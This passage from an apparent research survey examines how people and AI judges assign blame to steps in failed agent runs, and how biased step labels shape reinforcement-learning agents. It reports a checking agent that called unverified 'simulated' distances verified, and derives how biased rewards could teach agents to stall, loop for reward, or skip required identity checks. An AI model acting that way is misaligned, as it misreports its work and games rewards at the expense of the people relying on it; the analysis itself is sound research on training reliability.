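Later datasets define the step to blame in their own ways. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete logs, and their annotators looked for the earliest point at which failure had become inevitable. If one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error, the label goes to the failed check, because the attempt could still have succeeded until then. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end, and excludes later steps that only passed the error on. When one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second follows it, the label goes to the instruction.

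The choice of definition matters a lot in the refund report example. The agent queried last year's table at step 2, skipped the date check at step 4 and sent the wrong total at step 5.

| Rule | Step to label |
|---|---|
| Who&When, formal definition | 2 |
| Who&When, most serious mistake | 2 by lost chance of success, perhaps 4 by carelessness |
| TraceElephant, failure inevitable | 4 |
| LongRCA Bench, earliest unrepaired decisive error | 2 |

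Under TraceElephant's rule, the answer is step 4, because the agent could still have caught the error until then and never checks the date later. An annotator who marks step 4 is following instructions, but comparing her labels with those from LongRCA Bench would wrongly make her look biased toward late steps.

None of these rules produces the advantage of each step. The formal definition in Who&When ignores how much difference a mistake made, as long as correcting it would have been enough for the task to succeed. The slow website gets the label even if most attempts that use it succeed. Taking the earliest error amounts to requiring a primacy effect. This helps a developer find where a problem began, but it is a misleading measure of which step did the most harm.

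### How far experts agree

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. Before discussing any cases, their three annotators, all experienced in building and debugging such systems, reached 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. If random labels for the step disagreed 90% of the time, an alpha of 0.64 would mean the annotators disagreed about 32% of the time.

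These figures are respectable, but it is unclear how many failures they are based on. The annotators divided the logs evenly among themselves in the first round, and alpha can only be calculated from logs with at least two labels. Chen and colleagues do not report how many logs had more than one label.

LongRCA Bench gives a clearer picture of long trajectories. It contains 1,140 failures in tasks such as fixing software, planning trips and using websites, with a median length of 145 recorded steps. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science did the labeling, and for 294 trajectories more than one of them submitted a full set of labels. That gave 310 pairs of independent labels to compare:

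| Distance between the two labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps apart | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps apart | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

Two annotators would hardly ever pick the same step by chance from so many, so 40.3% agreement is well above guesswork. When they disagreed, the steps they chose were usually far apart, either because they had found different errors or because only one of them had traced an error back to its source. They agreed more often on which team member was responsible (66.1%), but agreement by chance is also more likely there. Always naming the member most often responsible in each group of tasks would match about 40% of the final labels.

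Small differences between labels can come from conventions about which step to mark. In one failed travel-planning task, an agent recorded five places to stay and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. The final label is on the first of these records, step 73, but the place that ended up in the itinerary came from step 74. Someone who asked which correction would have fixed the budget could reasonably have marked step 74.

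Agreement on these labels is well below the 89.1% that Fan and colleagues reported, but their annotators labeled every step, and many steps in a typical log are easy to label. Choosing one step out of 145 is harder, and two annotators who disagree about what started the problem will not match at all.

Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement before the labels were final. They had two experts review the disagreements, and removed 60 of the 1,200 reviewed failures because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. Everyone who worked on the labels knew that the attempt had failed and could consult the official result. The review would not have removed any hindsight bias they shared, because the reviewers knew the result too.

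### Where errors begin and where people put them

The final labels often fall well before the end of the sequence, so they don't show annotators simply blaming whatever happened last. In LongRCA Bench, the labeled step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of cases more than 100 steps followed it. In TraceElephant, the labels for two of the three systems were heavily concentrated in the early steps, where a central orchestrator had planned the work. However, both teams had told their annotators to look for an early point, and even an early label can fall later than it should.

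Wang and colleagues compared the human labels in Who&When with a language model's judgments of where errors start. The model, Claude, read 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, from beginning to end without seeing the labels. For each run, it recorded what the researchers call the origin, the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure. The origin matched the human label in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, came before it in 37 and came after it in 11. When it came earlier, the median gap was three steps.

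At first sight, this looks like the recency effect. When the error began before the step that people labeled, it was usually because a wrong assumption had already entered the agents' plan or list of facts, and the labeled step only acted on it. A person who skimmed the plan and read the failed search closely would label the later step.

But the two labels are defined differently. The origin is the first mistake that led to the failure, while a decisive error must be one whose correction would have prevented it. Suppose the plan says that a museum is open on Mondays, and an agent later misreads the opening hours on the museum's website. Correcting the plan might not have helped, because the agent would still have misread the website. The human label on the later step would then be right. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the earlier mistake corrected, so nobody knows how many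 of the 37 cases are like this.

The language model could be wrong too. It rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs, and Wang and colleagues have so far had people check only the 11 cases in which it placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did. In most of those cases, the agents repaired the mistake that people had labeled, and a different mistake led to the failure. A repaired mistake does not fit the definition of a decisive error. So in this comparison, the human labels that most clearly look wrong are the ones placed too early.

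In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure. In some of these, correcting either fault alone may not have prevented the failure, in which case the run had no decisive error. The annotators still had to choose a step. Their choice could not be right or wrong by the formal definition, but we could still learn something from it about what draws people's attention.

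### Late steps that deserve a label

The same study gives a good reason to mark some later steps. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

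Under the path model of blame, an agent has both the obligation and the capacity to prevent a failure if checking is its job and it has the evidence it needs. So an annotator who blames a missed check, like the one in the refund report, isn't necessarily swayed by how late the check came in the sequence. Blaming a later agent is harder to defend if that agent had no sign that anything was wrong and only passed on what it received.

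Wang and colleagues also found a kind of failure that the human annotators could not label correctly, because they had to name an agent. In 26 of the 58 runs with the fixed team, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the software that ran the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators named the orchestrator in four of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21.

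So the annotators mostly did not blame the agent involved in the most visible and most recent failure. The labels fit two explanations. The annotators may have been right to look further back, if an earlier mistake would have ruined the answer even without the crash. Or they may have picked the web surfer because the rules required them to blame an agent and it had filled much of the log with unsuccessful searches. That would resemble the driving experiment, where participants held the AI assistant responsible in proportion to how long it drove.

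### Telling bias from disagreement

None of these experiments and datasets measures whether expert annotators are biased toward blaming late, odd or visibly failing steps. Agreement between annotators cannot reveal such a bias, because two annotators who always blamed the last step would agree perfectly. Unbiased annotators would also often disagree about a long and confusing log. Detecting the bias requires a reference for which step was to blame that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

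One possible source is a set of failures in which researchers inserted the error and so know where it is. Zhang and colleagues list one such dataset, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 trajectories, of which people have reviewed 100. Its trajectories average only 7.5 steps, so few errors can be far from the end. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than those agents make on their own.

Even with a good reference, if the rule is to label the earliest error, a late label doesn't show whether the annotator missed the earlier error or thought it mattered less. Suppose that 100 trajectories each contain two mistakes, and that correcting either one would have prevented the failure. The correct label is always the earlier mistake. An annotator who overlooks it in 30 trajectories and finds only the later one will choose too late a step in all 30, even with no tendency to blame later actions. An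 annotator who sees both mistakes every time but thinks the later one matters more in those same 30 will produce the same labels, although the first annotator needs help finding errors and the second needs a different way of weighing them.

To tell them apart, researchers could choose pairs of mistakes that lowered the chance of success by the same measured amount, point out both to annotators, and ask which lowered it more. An unbiased annotator would choose the later mistake about half the time. The same design would work for odd steps and for steps that return an error message, by pairing each with an ordinary-looking step that did equal damage.

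## What skewed step labels teach an agent

A judge's label on the wrong step wastes some of a developer's time during debugging, but it can change what the agent does on later tasks if the developer trains the agent on it. How much harm this does depends on how the training method turns a label into a change in behavior.

### Two methods that turn blame into reward

Two methods from September and October 2026 train agents on a language model's judgments about which steps were to blame. Both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which an agent attempts the same task several times. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, positive if the attempt scored above the average for those attempts and negative if below.

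*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) replaces this equal credit with credit based on the judgments of a language model, GPT-5.4. The judge reads six attempts at a task, writes a list of criteria and marks each attempt as passing or failing each one. A second prompt asks it which steps were "causally responsible" for each verdict, meaning that removing or changing them would have altered the verdict. It must cite at least one step every time. For an omission, it cites either the moment when the agent should have acted or the final step by which it should have done so. In the refund report, the judge could therefore blame the missing date check on step 4, when the agent computed the total, or on step 5, the last moment before the report went out. This rule can put blame on a late step even if the judge has no recency effect.

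Steps with a larger share of passed criteria get more credit when an attempt scored above average, and steps with a larger share of failed criteria get more blame when it scored below average. In one logged attempt, two early steps whose only criterion passed got three times as much credit as two later steps with one pass and two fails. The median step has one citation, so a single verdict often decides how much credit or blame a step gets. A wrong citation can move credit or blame between steps, but it can't turn credit into blame, because all the steps in an attempt keep the same sign.

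Training with step credit raised Qwen3.6-27B's task completion rate in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, from 69.4% to 85.3%. The same method without step credit reached 82.1%, ordinary GRPO with the benchmark's own success tests reached 80.0%, and even random rewards reached 74.0%. Step credit therefore added about three points, but Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs. They acknowledge that a higher score does not show that the credit went to the right steps.

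In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent diagnoses its own attempt after it learns whether it succeeded. For each error, the agent names the type and the step and gives an exact quote, and the software discards errors whose quotes it can't find. The method then compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and gives more weight to error types that predict failure and none to types that don't. Finally, it divides a limited penalty among the diagnosed steps.

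The penalties give some protection against the abnormality effect. If the agent reports odd but harmless commands as errors equally often in successes and failures, their penalty should fall to zero. But the agent knows the result when it writes its diagnosis, so hindsight could lead it to report these commands mainly after failures. They would then seem to predict failure and keep their penalty.

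A small model trained with FAULT completed 91.0% of unseen household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, compared with 80.6% when the same starting checkpoint was trained with an earlier method, GiGPO. On a simulated shopping site, FAULT scored 88.5 and GiGPO 83.5, although FAULT's training used a more finely graded reward. FAULT did slightly worse than GiGPO on search questions with at most four steps, scoring 43.8% against 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that step credit helps more in longer tasks, where the final result is further from the mistake.

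They also used a separate language model to mark the decisive error in 300 failed attempts. FAULT put its largest penalty on that step in 82 of them, compared with 21 for GiGPO. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random order 0.266. GiGPO's largest penalty usually fell several steps too late. GiGPO uses no judge and only compares the results of attempts that passed through the same situation, so late blame can come from a training method's calculations as well as from a judge.

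FAULT's diagnoses are far from exact. Before reinforcement learning began, the agent placed the main error within two steps of a stronger model's answer in only 48% of held-out attempts. Agreement with another language model is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct, because the two models may share a bias. The experiments on recency, abnormality and outcome bias tested people, so the idea that the judges in DRACO and FAULT have the same tendencies is only a hypothesis.

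### Why more labels do not remove a bias

Suppose skipping the date check has an advantage of −0.20, and judges' labels scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent learns very little from one label, but the average of 2,500 independent labels will usually fall within 0.02 of the true value. If judges also mark the step 0.15 too harshly, the average settles near −0.35, however many labels the developer buys.

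Random errors in step labels slow learning. If judges flip 10% of yes-or-no labels at random, the difference between good and bad steps shrinks, on average, to 80% of its true size but keeps its direction. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) reports that its method, which uses approvals and rejections of whole attempts to learn how much blame each step deserves, holds up under moderate to high label noise. That result does not cover systematic errors, which always favor the same kind of step. A judge model makes this kind of error when it misreads the same command in the same way every time.

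### Harshness toward every option cancels out

The four derivations below are our own, and they are predictions, not findings. They assume that a developer uses each step label directly as an advantage, instead of comparing segments or estimating labels from reruns. Q is the chance of success after an action, and Z is the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

GRPO belongs to a family of methods called policy-gradient training, which makes an action more likely if its label is above the agent's average at that point. In the simplest case, the agent has one adjustable preference for each action, and the expected change is proportional to:

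probability of the action × (its label − the average label at that point)

At step 4 of the refund report, the agent checks the date with probability 0.25 and skips it with probability 0.75. The advantages are +0.60 and −0.20, so the preference for checking changes by +0.15 and the preference for skipping by −0.15. If a judge takes 0.30 off both labels, the average also falls by 0.30, so the changes stay the same.

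This holds for any policy-gradient update. The expected update multiplies each action's label by the gradient of its probability, meaning how that probability changes as the agent's settings change, and adds up the results. If a judge adds the same amount b to every action's label, the extra part is:

sum of (b × gradient of each probability) = b × gradient of (sum of the probabilities) = b × gradient of 1 = 0

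MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) rely on the same fact in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. In their analysis, an agent still learns correctly if its feedback equals Q minus any amount that does not depend on the action.

If a judge is equally harsh about everything the agent could do at a late point, the harshness does not change the average update, though it can make the updates noisier. This no longer holds if the developer trains only on steps with positive labels. Taking 0.30 off a useful step with an advantage of +0.10 would lower its label to −0.20 and remove it from the training data.

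### Blaming the action that ends a failed run

A recency effect does more damage when the agent can choose which action comes last. Let r be the extra blame that a judge puts on the action that ends a failed run, beyond what its effect on the chance of success justifies. The action fails with probability 1 − Q, so the expected addition to its label is:

−r(1 − Q)

An action that continues the run avoids this penalty, so the agent learns to put off finishing. Suppose the agent would succeed with probability 0.60 if it answered now, but 0.55 if it first ran a pointless search, because it might run out of time. With r = 0.20, the penalty for answering is 0.08, which lowers the value of answering to 0.52. The labels then favor the search, at 0.55.

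The advantage already rewards a useful final check for improving the chance of success. The extra term also rewards steps that improve nothing, so it doesn't teach healthy caution, though it could look that way because the penalty is largest when the agent is likely to fail. The extra term stops favoring delay only at the agent's turn limit, where any action would end the run.

The published results show no sign of this. In DRACO, agents trained with step credit took an average of 14.7 turns on AppWorld's standard test tasks, compared with 16.4 without it. FAULT also produced shorter runs than GRPO. Either the judges don't put much extra blame on final actions, or their penalties for wasted steps outweigh it.

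### Giving unusual actions more credit and more blame

Let u be how unusual an action seems to the judge, from 0 to 1, and let k be the size of the abnormality effect. If the judge adds ku after a success and subtracts ku after a failure, the expected addition is:

ku × Q − ku × (1 − Q) = ku(2Q − 1)

At a 30% chance of success, the skew adds −0.4ku to an action's expected label. Suppose an unusual action raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, so its advantage is +0.10. If ku = 0.30, its expected label is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, and the agent learns to avoid a useful new approach. If the judge bases u on how much the action differs from what the agent usually does, avoiding the action also makes it rarer, which raises u and makes the next penalty larger.

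The bias becomes positive when success is more likely than failure. An odd action that lowers the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.80 has an advantage of −0.05 but an expected label of −0.05 + 0.18 = +0.13. So the bias discourages helpful odd actions on hard tasks and encourages harmful ones on easy tasks.

The bias balances out at a 50% chance of success only if credit and blame are equally strong. If judges add twice as much blame after failures as credit after successes, the bias lowers the average label for unusual actions whenever the chance of success is below two-thirds. The formula also leaves out cases where either of two errors alone would have caused the failure. People tend to rate the rarer event as less of a cause in such cases, so the rarer error would get somewhat less blame.

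### Letting the result into a label for correct procedure

Some developers want labels that measure only whether a step followed the correct procedure. Call this correct label C, with 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. If the judge adds c whenever the attempt succeeds, the label is C + cZ, and its expected value is:

C + cQ

Q equals the value of the position plus the action's advantage. The value is the same for every action at that point, so only C plus c times the advantage affects learning. The process label has become partly an outcome label again, and it rewards bad steps that happen to work.

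Aiyer and colleagues' replication of the bypass study gives a rough estimate of c. Success raised the average rating of the same decision by 1.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3, about 0.23 of the full range. Suppose that skipping a required identity check raises the chance of closing a case from 0.60 to 0.95, because some customers can't find their documents. With c = 0.23, skipping the check gains 0.23 × 0.35 = 0.08.

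That won't outweigh clear labels of 0 for skipping the check and 1 for doing it. But if the judge treated the omission as a trivial fault worth 0.05, it would teach the agent to skip the check, and if the judge overlooked the omission, it alone would determine what the agent learns. Many of the apparent successes that Cao and colleagues re-examined concealed a violation, so a bonus for success may often reward breaking a rule.

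The term c covers only the result's influence on the judge beyond any reasonable inference the judge can draw from it about whether the step was correct.

### What the refund agent would learn

In the refund report, the agent opens the wrong table before it runs the odd command at step 3. The table below uses invented values (r = 0.30 and k = 0.25) and assumes that the judge finds only step 3 unusual (u = 1).

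| Step | Advantage | With extra blame for the last action | With extra weight on unusual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: queries the wrong table | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3: runs a harmless odd command | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4: skips the date check | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 5: sends the report | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |

Extra blame for the last action makes sending the report look worse than skipping the check. Across all the agent's attempts, 20% of which fail, sending loses an average of 0.06. If the agent could reformat the report instead, with no effect on its chance of success, that action would get a label of 0. The agent would then learn to reformat reports instead of sending them. It would not learn to check the date at that point, because it never tries to.

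The odd command gets −0.10 here because the success rate after opening the wrong table is 0.30. Over all attempts, the success rate is 0.80, and the same command would get +0.15 on average. An agent that can't tell which table it has opened would probably learn from the average and run the useless command more often. This happens only if the judge wrongly believes that the command had some effect.

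The same bias could help at step 4. Checking the date is the less common choice, and it leads to success 90% of the time, so a judge who noticed that it was unusual would give it extra credit. Including the result in the label would also help at this step. With c = 0.23, the label for checking is 1 + 0.23 × 0.90 = 1.21, and the label for skipping is 0.23 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the gap grows from 1 to about 1.18. The drawback is that the wrong query and the missing check in the lucky twin each get 0.23 instead of 0.

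### When the agent adds up its labels

Some training methods treat each step label as a reward and teach the agent to maximize the total. An action then gets credit for the labels of all the steps that follow it. The four biases have different effects under these methods.

| What the judge adds | Labels used as advantages | Labels summed as rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount to every step | No effect on average | A penalty favors short runs, and a bonus favors long ones |
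| −r to the last action of a failed run | The agent puts off finishing | Failure costs r more, whichever action comes last |
| Extra credit or blame for unusual actions | Each odd action gains or loses by itself | Earlier steps also gain or lose by leading to odd actions |
| c to every step of a successful run | The agent partly pursues success | A longer success earns a larger total bonus |

Summing therefore removes the reason to put off finishing, as long as a run that times out gets the same blame and the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones. But it creates a new problem even when each label is correct on its own. If each correct query earns +1, the agent can raise its total by making more correct queries than the task needs.

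Changes in value do not have this problem if the developer measures them on a fixed scale. An agent that gains 0.20 and then returns to where it started loses the same 0.20, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

### How people reward a learner

People who teach with rewards often create such circles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues contrasted two ways a teacher might intend rewards, either as something for the learner to collect or as messages about what is correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave a fuller account in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). In their first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The participants rated 24 separate moves on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1).

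Thirty-six of the 39 gave feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in a loop. One six-step loop took the dog up the path and back through the garden to where it started, and earned an average total of +1.20. A dog that maximized its rewards would keep walking the loop and never enter the house, though one that took the same feedback as information about each move could learn the right route.

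Participants meant different things by a reward. Fifteen mostly rewarded moves in the right direction and punished other moves. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so they were judging whether the move was allowed rather than whether it made progress. Step labels for AI agents also mix these two judgments. If an agent's total reward includes a positive label for every allowed step, the agent can increase that total by taking extra steps that make no progress.

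In two further experiments, people trained one dog that improved over several days. They gradually reduced their rewards for correct intermediate steps but were still giving them after seven perfect days. By then the average total for the six-step loop was no longer reliably above zero, so people may eventually remove some of these loops. In the first of these experiments, steps closer to the house earned larger rewards, but in the second there was no significant difference.

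Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, extended the idea to punishment. They found that people think a harmless punishment that sends a clear message will work as well as a harmful one. So the size of a negative label may partly reflect how strongly the judge wants to make a point rather than how much the step reduced the chance of success.

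MacGlashan and colleagues found that feedback also depends on how well the learner has been doing. They told participants that a virtual dog was bad, alright or good at the task because of earlier training, and showed them two attempts at that level. On the third attempt, every dog took a safe but slow route. Participants rated the first step of that route from −50 to 50.

| Earlier behavior | Average feedback for the same step |
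|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback therefore resembles an advantage, which also compares an action with the learner's current behavior. The match is only partial, because a dog that had been alright and did the same again got −18.3, when its advantage should be about zero. Participants seem to have compared the dog's behavior with what they wanted it to do as well as with what it had done before.

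The COACH algorithm uses human feedback directly as an advantage. One of its developers used it to train a robot in five behaviors, each in under two minutes. An older algorithm, TAMER, treats feedback as a measure of how good an action is, and it could unlearn correct behavior. After many rewards for staying still, one weaker reward lowered TAMER's estimate of that action so much that the robot moved forward instead.

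COACH also has its own recency rule, which applies feedback to a stretch of recent actions and gives older ones less weight. At one of its settings, an action 20 steps back gets about 36% of the weight of the latest one. The rule makes sense when a trainer reacts to a robot in real time, but a judge who reads a finished log can name the step she means.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that the original COACH algorithm can behave suboptimally even when trainers give true advantages, so an agent can learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback if the algorithm handles it badly. They proved that a revised version, episodic COACH, converges with three kinds of feedback, including advantages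 and rewards.

### From a biased reward model to a biased agent

Bias in people's labels usually reaches the agent through a process reward model. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined a different systematic error, giving too much credit to plausible but wrong steps. In the human labels Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. Agrawal and colleagues argue that models trained on such uneven data learn to approve too many steps. One widely used model recognized 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of incorrect ones.

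Their analysis shows how this error reaches the agent. In a common form of training, which rewards high scores but limits how far the agent moves from its original behavior, the best new policy is:

new probability of a step ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β controls how closely the agent stays to its original behavior. With β = 0.1, a score that is 0.20 too high multiplies the odds that the agent takes the step by e², or about 7.4. The same formula applies to excess blame. If a reward model learned to score sending the refund report 0.27 too low, the odds of sending it would fall to about one-fifteenth of what they should be.

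Too much credit and too much blame can have different effects. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for best-of-N selection, where a system writes many answers and picks one that the reward model accepts. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and α the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. If the model accepts every correct answer, the chance of picking a correct one can't rise above:

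p / [p + (1 − p)α]

If 30% of answers are correct and the model accepts 69.3% of the wrong ones, this limit is 38%, however many answers the system writes. If the model never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some correct ones only means the system has to write more answers. By this reasoning, blaming a harmless last step wastes time, while overlooking the real mistake does lasting damage. During training, however, excess blame can also do lasting damage, because the agent may stop trying the useful actions it was punished for.

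Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains the reward model to rank a correct next step above an incorrect one from the same position. On one benchmark, it cut the share of wrong steps the model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. They also report better results from using the improved model to select answers and train agents. This supports the claim that systematic errors in step scores affect what an agent does.

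DRACO reports a related case in which Qwen3.6-27B judged its own attempts in place of GPT-5.4. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. Its rate of lenient errors rose from 22.1% early in training to 34.9% late in training. The agent trained on its own judgments completed 79.3% of the standard AppWorld tasks, compared with 85.3% for the one trained on GPT-5.4's. Qwen3.6-27B also wrote different criteria, so leniency may explain only part of the gap.

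None of these studies trained an agent on labels with a measured recency, abnormality or outcome bias. MacGlashan and colleagues measured how people's feedback shifted, but the virtual dogs in that experiment followed a script and did not learn from the feedback. The sizes of r, k and c in real step labels are therefore unknown, and so is how much they would change a trained agent's behavior.

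## Feedback on segments and comparisons between them

A developer can avoid numerical labels by showing a judge two segments and asking which is better, so a strict judge and a lenient one can give the same answer. Christiano and colleagues popularized this method in 2017 by training agents on people's choices between short clips of behavior. The judge no longer has to name a bad step, but biases in how she assigns blame can still determine which segment she picks. The training algorithm then has to infer which steps led to her choice.

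### From choices to rewards

The program starts with a guess at the reward for each step. From these rewards it calculates a score for each segment, x₁ and x₂, and predicts the judge's choice with a logistic rule:

P(judge prefers segment 1) = 1 / [1 + e^(x₂ − x₁)]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The program then adjusts its rewards to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Economists and psychologists use the same probability rule to model choices in general.

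The result depends on what the score stands for. Developers usually assume that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment:

x = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that partial return leaves out where a segment starts and ends. If one car is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another has escaped a crash with only a scrape, partial return favors the first car because only the second has lost any reward so far.

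They propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the total reward an agent can expect from situation s if it always makes the best decision, and Q\*(s, a) the total it can expect if it first takes action a. Then:

regret = sum over the steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

x = −regret

Regret is like a negative advantage, but it compares an action with the best the agent could have done, not with the agent's average. An action that is better than average can therefore still have some regret.

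Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which every move has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. One segment contains two moves toward the goal, and the other contains two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The segment toward the goal has a regret of 0. The segment away from it has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the segment toward the goal 98% of the time.

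### How well regret fits people's choices

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount for most moves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

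| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Typical probability given to a person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is a rough conversion of the error. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The clearest sign that people look beyond partial return is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position compared with where it started.

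The regret model also needed fewer choices to learn a good reward. It produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model when learning from sets of roughly 18 to 91 choices, and both models always produced near-optimal driving with about 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data to help the partial return model. Without that data, the partial return model performed worse than random driving.

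The delivery game involved no chance, so participants' choices show that people care where a segment starts and ends, but don't show whether people forgive bad luck. The game was also easier to judge than an agent's log because participants knew what every move cost. The regret model assumes that judges can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when they know less about the task.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models and justifies this by citing how people imagine alternatives and future results. If judges do compare segments this way, the recency and abnormality effects could also influence their choices, because both seem to depend partly on which alternatives come to mind.

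### A good decision with bad luck

Regret measures the quality of decisions, while partial return measures the rewards that followed. Outcome bias should therefore move a judge away from regret and toward partial return. Suppose a judge compares two attempts at the refund report, both starting just before step 4, after the agent has opened the wrong table. In one, the agent checks the date but the report still turns out wrong. In the other, it never checks, but the two years' figures happen to match and the report is right. As before, the chance of success is 0.90 with a check and 0.10 without one. We assume that even the best decisions could not raise these chances.

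| | Checks the date, report wrong | Never checks, report right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return (1 for success) | 0 | 1 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.80 |
| Luck | −0.90 | +0.90 |

The partial return model predicts that the judge will choose the lucky attempt 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that she will choose the careful one 69% of the time.

We can describe a judge between these extremes by giving luck a weight w:

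x = −regret + w × luck

She judges only the decisions when w = 0, and makes the same choices as the partial return model when w = 1, provided both segments start from the same point and run to the end of the task. In this example, she prefers the lucky attempt once w passes 0.44. People rate decisions by their results even when they know the odds, so w is probably above zero for many judges, but nobody has measured it for people judging agents' logs.

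If segments stop before the end of the episode, outcome bias does not turn regret into partial return. A judge who gives credit or blame for luck may still notice that a car is about to hit a wall, which partial return does not include.

Misleading pairs like this one are rare when one decision is much better than the other. If a developer pairs one attempt that checks with one that doesn't, the careless attempt will succeed and the careful one will fail in 1% of pairs. Judging by results does more damage when a gamble is worth about as much as the alternative. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who always picks the better result will rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss third, so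 her rankings don't show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who goes by regret would rank the losing gamble above the safe option when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9.

Some inconsistency in people's choices can help the partial return model here. If people choose less consistently when two results are close in value, the program can learn something about the size of the rewards from their choices.

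### Mistaking advantage for reward

A program can also misinterpret feedback from judges who ignore luck completely. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes partial return. The program then learns an estimate of each action's optimal advantage rather than its reward. Optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

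If the estimate is exact, the mistake does little harm. The sum of these numbers is at most 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by taking the best action every time. The agent may learn faster than it would from the true reward, because each number immediately shows whether the action was the best one.

Estimates are rarely exact, however, and comparisons between segments with the same number of steps can't correct an error that is the same for every step. Adding 0.05 to the number for every step raises both scores equally and leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the program can't use the choices to work out where zero should be. But as with any bonus on every step, an agent that adds up its numbers then has a reason never to finish. If the error is −0.05 instead, the agent may skip a final check that would have raised its chance of success by 0.03. Unbiased judges would not prevent this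 problem, because it arises when the program misinterprets their choices.

In simulations on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned numbers with agents that took the action with the highest number at each point. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the task should end and whether the agent could gain by going in a loop.

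Always taking the action with the highest number avoids the problem, because a constant error does not change which action ranks first. Another option is to add imaginary steps after the end of the task, each with a reward of 0, which moves the program's zero closer to the right place but not all the way. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot developers had largely avoided the problem by accident, because they trained the model to maximize the score of each reply separately. The problem can return when a developer adds up such scores over an agent's steps.

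### Where the cut falls

Whoever divides a trajectory into segments determines which action the judge sees last, whether the judge sees an earlier mistake and whether the judge sees the result. The table shows three segments from the failed refund report, assuming that the judge sees only the segment and learns the result if the segment runs to step 5.

| Segment | Last action | Shows the wrong query? | Shows the result? | Change in the agent's chance of success | Regret |
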